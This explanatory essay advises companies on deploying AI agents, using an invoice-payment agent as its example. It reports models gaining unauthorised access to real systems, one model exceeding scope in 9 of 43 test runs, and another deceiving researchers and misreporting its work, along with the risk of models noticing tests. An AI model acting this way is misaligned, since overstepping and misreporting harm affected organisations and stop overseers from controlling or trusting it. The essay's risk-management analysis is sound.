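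The manufacturer could let its agent pay only accounts already in the supplier file, up to $2,000 per payment and $20,000 a day. The payment system should enforce these limits, not the agent's instructions. The daily limit matters because an agent that makes the same mistake on every invoice could lose a great deal in small payments. It caps losses at $20,000 a day, a figure the manufacturer knows before it has any evidence of the agent's accuracy.

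A company also has to test that the limits it sets are in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Actually blocking internet access would have prevented all four incidents.

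### Actions that someone can undo

Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. If the system had marked the data for deletion but kept it for a week, the company could have restored it and lost very little, even though the agent would have made the same mistake.

Payments are harder to reverse, but the manufacturer can delay them. The agent could place each payment in a queue that the bank processes the next morning, and the first payment to any new account could wait until the clerk has phoned the supplier. Suppliers usually allow weeks for payment, so a day's delay does no harm. Many other agents can also tolerate delays. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond.

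A delay helps only if somebody checks the queue, and it is little use in a live conversation, where a customer may act on a wrong answer at once. For an agent that talks to customers, the nearest equivalent is a promise by the company to honour what the agent tells them. Air Canada refused to honour what its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt.

### Autonomy in stages

If Commonwealth Bank had run its voice bot for a few months with its full staff before announcing job cuts, it would probably have seen that the remaining calls still kept them busy. The manufacturer could introduce its agent in four stages:

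| Stage | What the agent does | Reason to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Processes copies of invoices while the clerk does the real work | The review rule qualifies on fresh invoices |
| 2. Approval | Prepares every payment for the clerk to approve | The clerk finds few errors, and catches most of those planted as a test |
| 3. Limited | Pays small, matched invoices from known suppliers | Random checks find errors no more often than the target allows |
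| 4. Wider | Pays larger invoices and more suppliers | None, but the limits and random checks stay |

It should be easy to move the agent back a stage. The manufacturer should write down in advance what would trigger this, such as any payment to an unknown account or a change of model. It should also keep enough staff to do the work by hand until the third stage has lasted for some months.

Developers use a similar sequence for the models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing a model during research, testing its alignment and monitoring it closely while OpenAI's own staff use it, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also started with internal use, where errors do less harm and experts are close by.

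In the first stage, the manufacturer pays for both the agent and the clerk and saves nothing, and a manager with a December deadline will want to skip it. The original business case should include the cost of this stage. If a project can't afford to pay for both for a few months, it probably depends on savings that nobody has confirmed yet.

### A named person

An employee responsible for keeping Air Canada's chatbot consistent with its website would have had a good chance of noticing the wrong answer about bereavement fares. Nothing in the tribunal's decision suggests that a particular employee had this job.

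Bain found that responsibility for agents was split almost evenly among IT departments, business units and central teams, and that most organisations had no clear owner. It advises chief executives to decide before launch who is personally accountable when an agent makes a serious mistake, and says the decision takes an afternoon.

A company may choose the person responsible for an agent in an afternoon, but giving that person the means to do the job takes longer. At the manufacturer, the finance manager would need the power to stop the agent without asking anyone, a weekly sample of its payments, and time to review them. Without these, the manager would take the blame for the agent's mistakes without being able to catch or stop them. A bonus for launching on time would be an especially bad idea for this manager.

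### Errors and actions beyond the agent's authority

An error count can fail to distinguish ordinary mistakes from actions that exceed an agent's authority. An agent that confuses two suppliers with similar names and pays the wrong one has made an ordinary mistake, because it was allowed to make payments. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details after the company has told it never to do so has exceeded its authority, even if the new details are correct. So has an agent that claims to have verified something it never checked.

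The distinction is based on what the agent did and doesn't require a theory of its motives. Some cases are still hard to classify. In the four incidents Anthropic described, the models had false information about where they were, so part of their conduct was arguably a factual mistake.

A more capable model will usually make fewer ordinary errors, but it may not stay within its authority any better. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, however, it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether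 it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI dropped the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

A company that compared the two models only on finished tasks might well have chosen GPT-6.1 Astra. Inaccurate reports would also undermine the review rule in the invoice example, which relies on the agent's stated confidence. An agent that misreports its work may mark the cases that most need review as certain.

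### Why a good routine record isn't enough

Suppose the manufacturer's agent processes 12,000 invoices in a year and never exceeds its authority. Most invoices match their purchase orders, so the agent can finish them without going near a limit. Perhaps only ten involved a blocked payment that the agent could have completed by breaking a rule. With no violations in those ten cases, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the agent's true rate of violations in such cases is below about 26%. If all 12,000 invoices had given the agent a reason and an opportunity to exceed its authority, the same record would have put that limit at about one in 4,000.

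Ordinary errors are easier to measure because the agent could make one on any invoice. A thousand routine invoices therefore provide good evidence of its accuracy on routine invoices, but very little evidence of how it behaves when a rule prevents it from finishing a task.

Evidence from Anthropic's models shows how much the situation matters. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no others as serious. The scan first filtered for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million transcripts. Most of the others probably gave the model no way to reach an outside system, so counting them makes such incidents look rarer than they are when a model has that access.

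The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. An invoice agent works under very different conditions, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it would overstep. But the result shows that a model can overstep often in one setting while its record elsewhere looks nearly perfect.

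Tests designed to provoke this behaviour are more informative than routine work, but they also have limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several: models may notice that they are being tested more often than the company believes, some harmful behaviour may appear only in hard-to-find contexts, and a model's tendencies may change suddenly as developers scale it up. The possibility of sudden change is a good reason to send an agent back a stage when its model changes, even if the new model scores higher.

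In October, METR reviewed the part of that report on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

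The same reasoning applies to a manufacturer's invoices as to catastrophic risk, though the stakes are much lower. If an agent is safe mainly because it can't do much, each upgrade makes that less reassuring. The developer and an outside evaluator have far more information than the manufacturer and still can't rule out that a model would exceed its authority, so the manufacturer can't settle that question, but it can choose what the agent can access.

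Companies already treat people this way. A firm may trust a clerk with a clean twenty-year record and still not let them both add a supplier and approve payments to it. The manufacturer can separate the same powers by giving the invoice agent no access to bank details. It can also have a clerk compare the bank's list of payments with the agent's report each morning. This takes a few minutes and would reveal any payment the agent left out, whether by mistake or on purpose.
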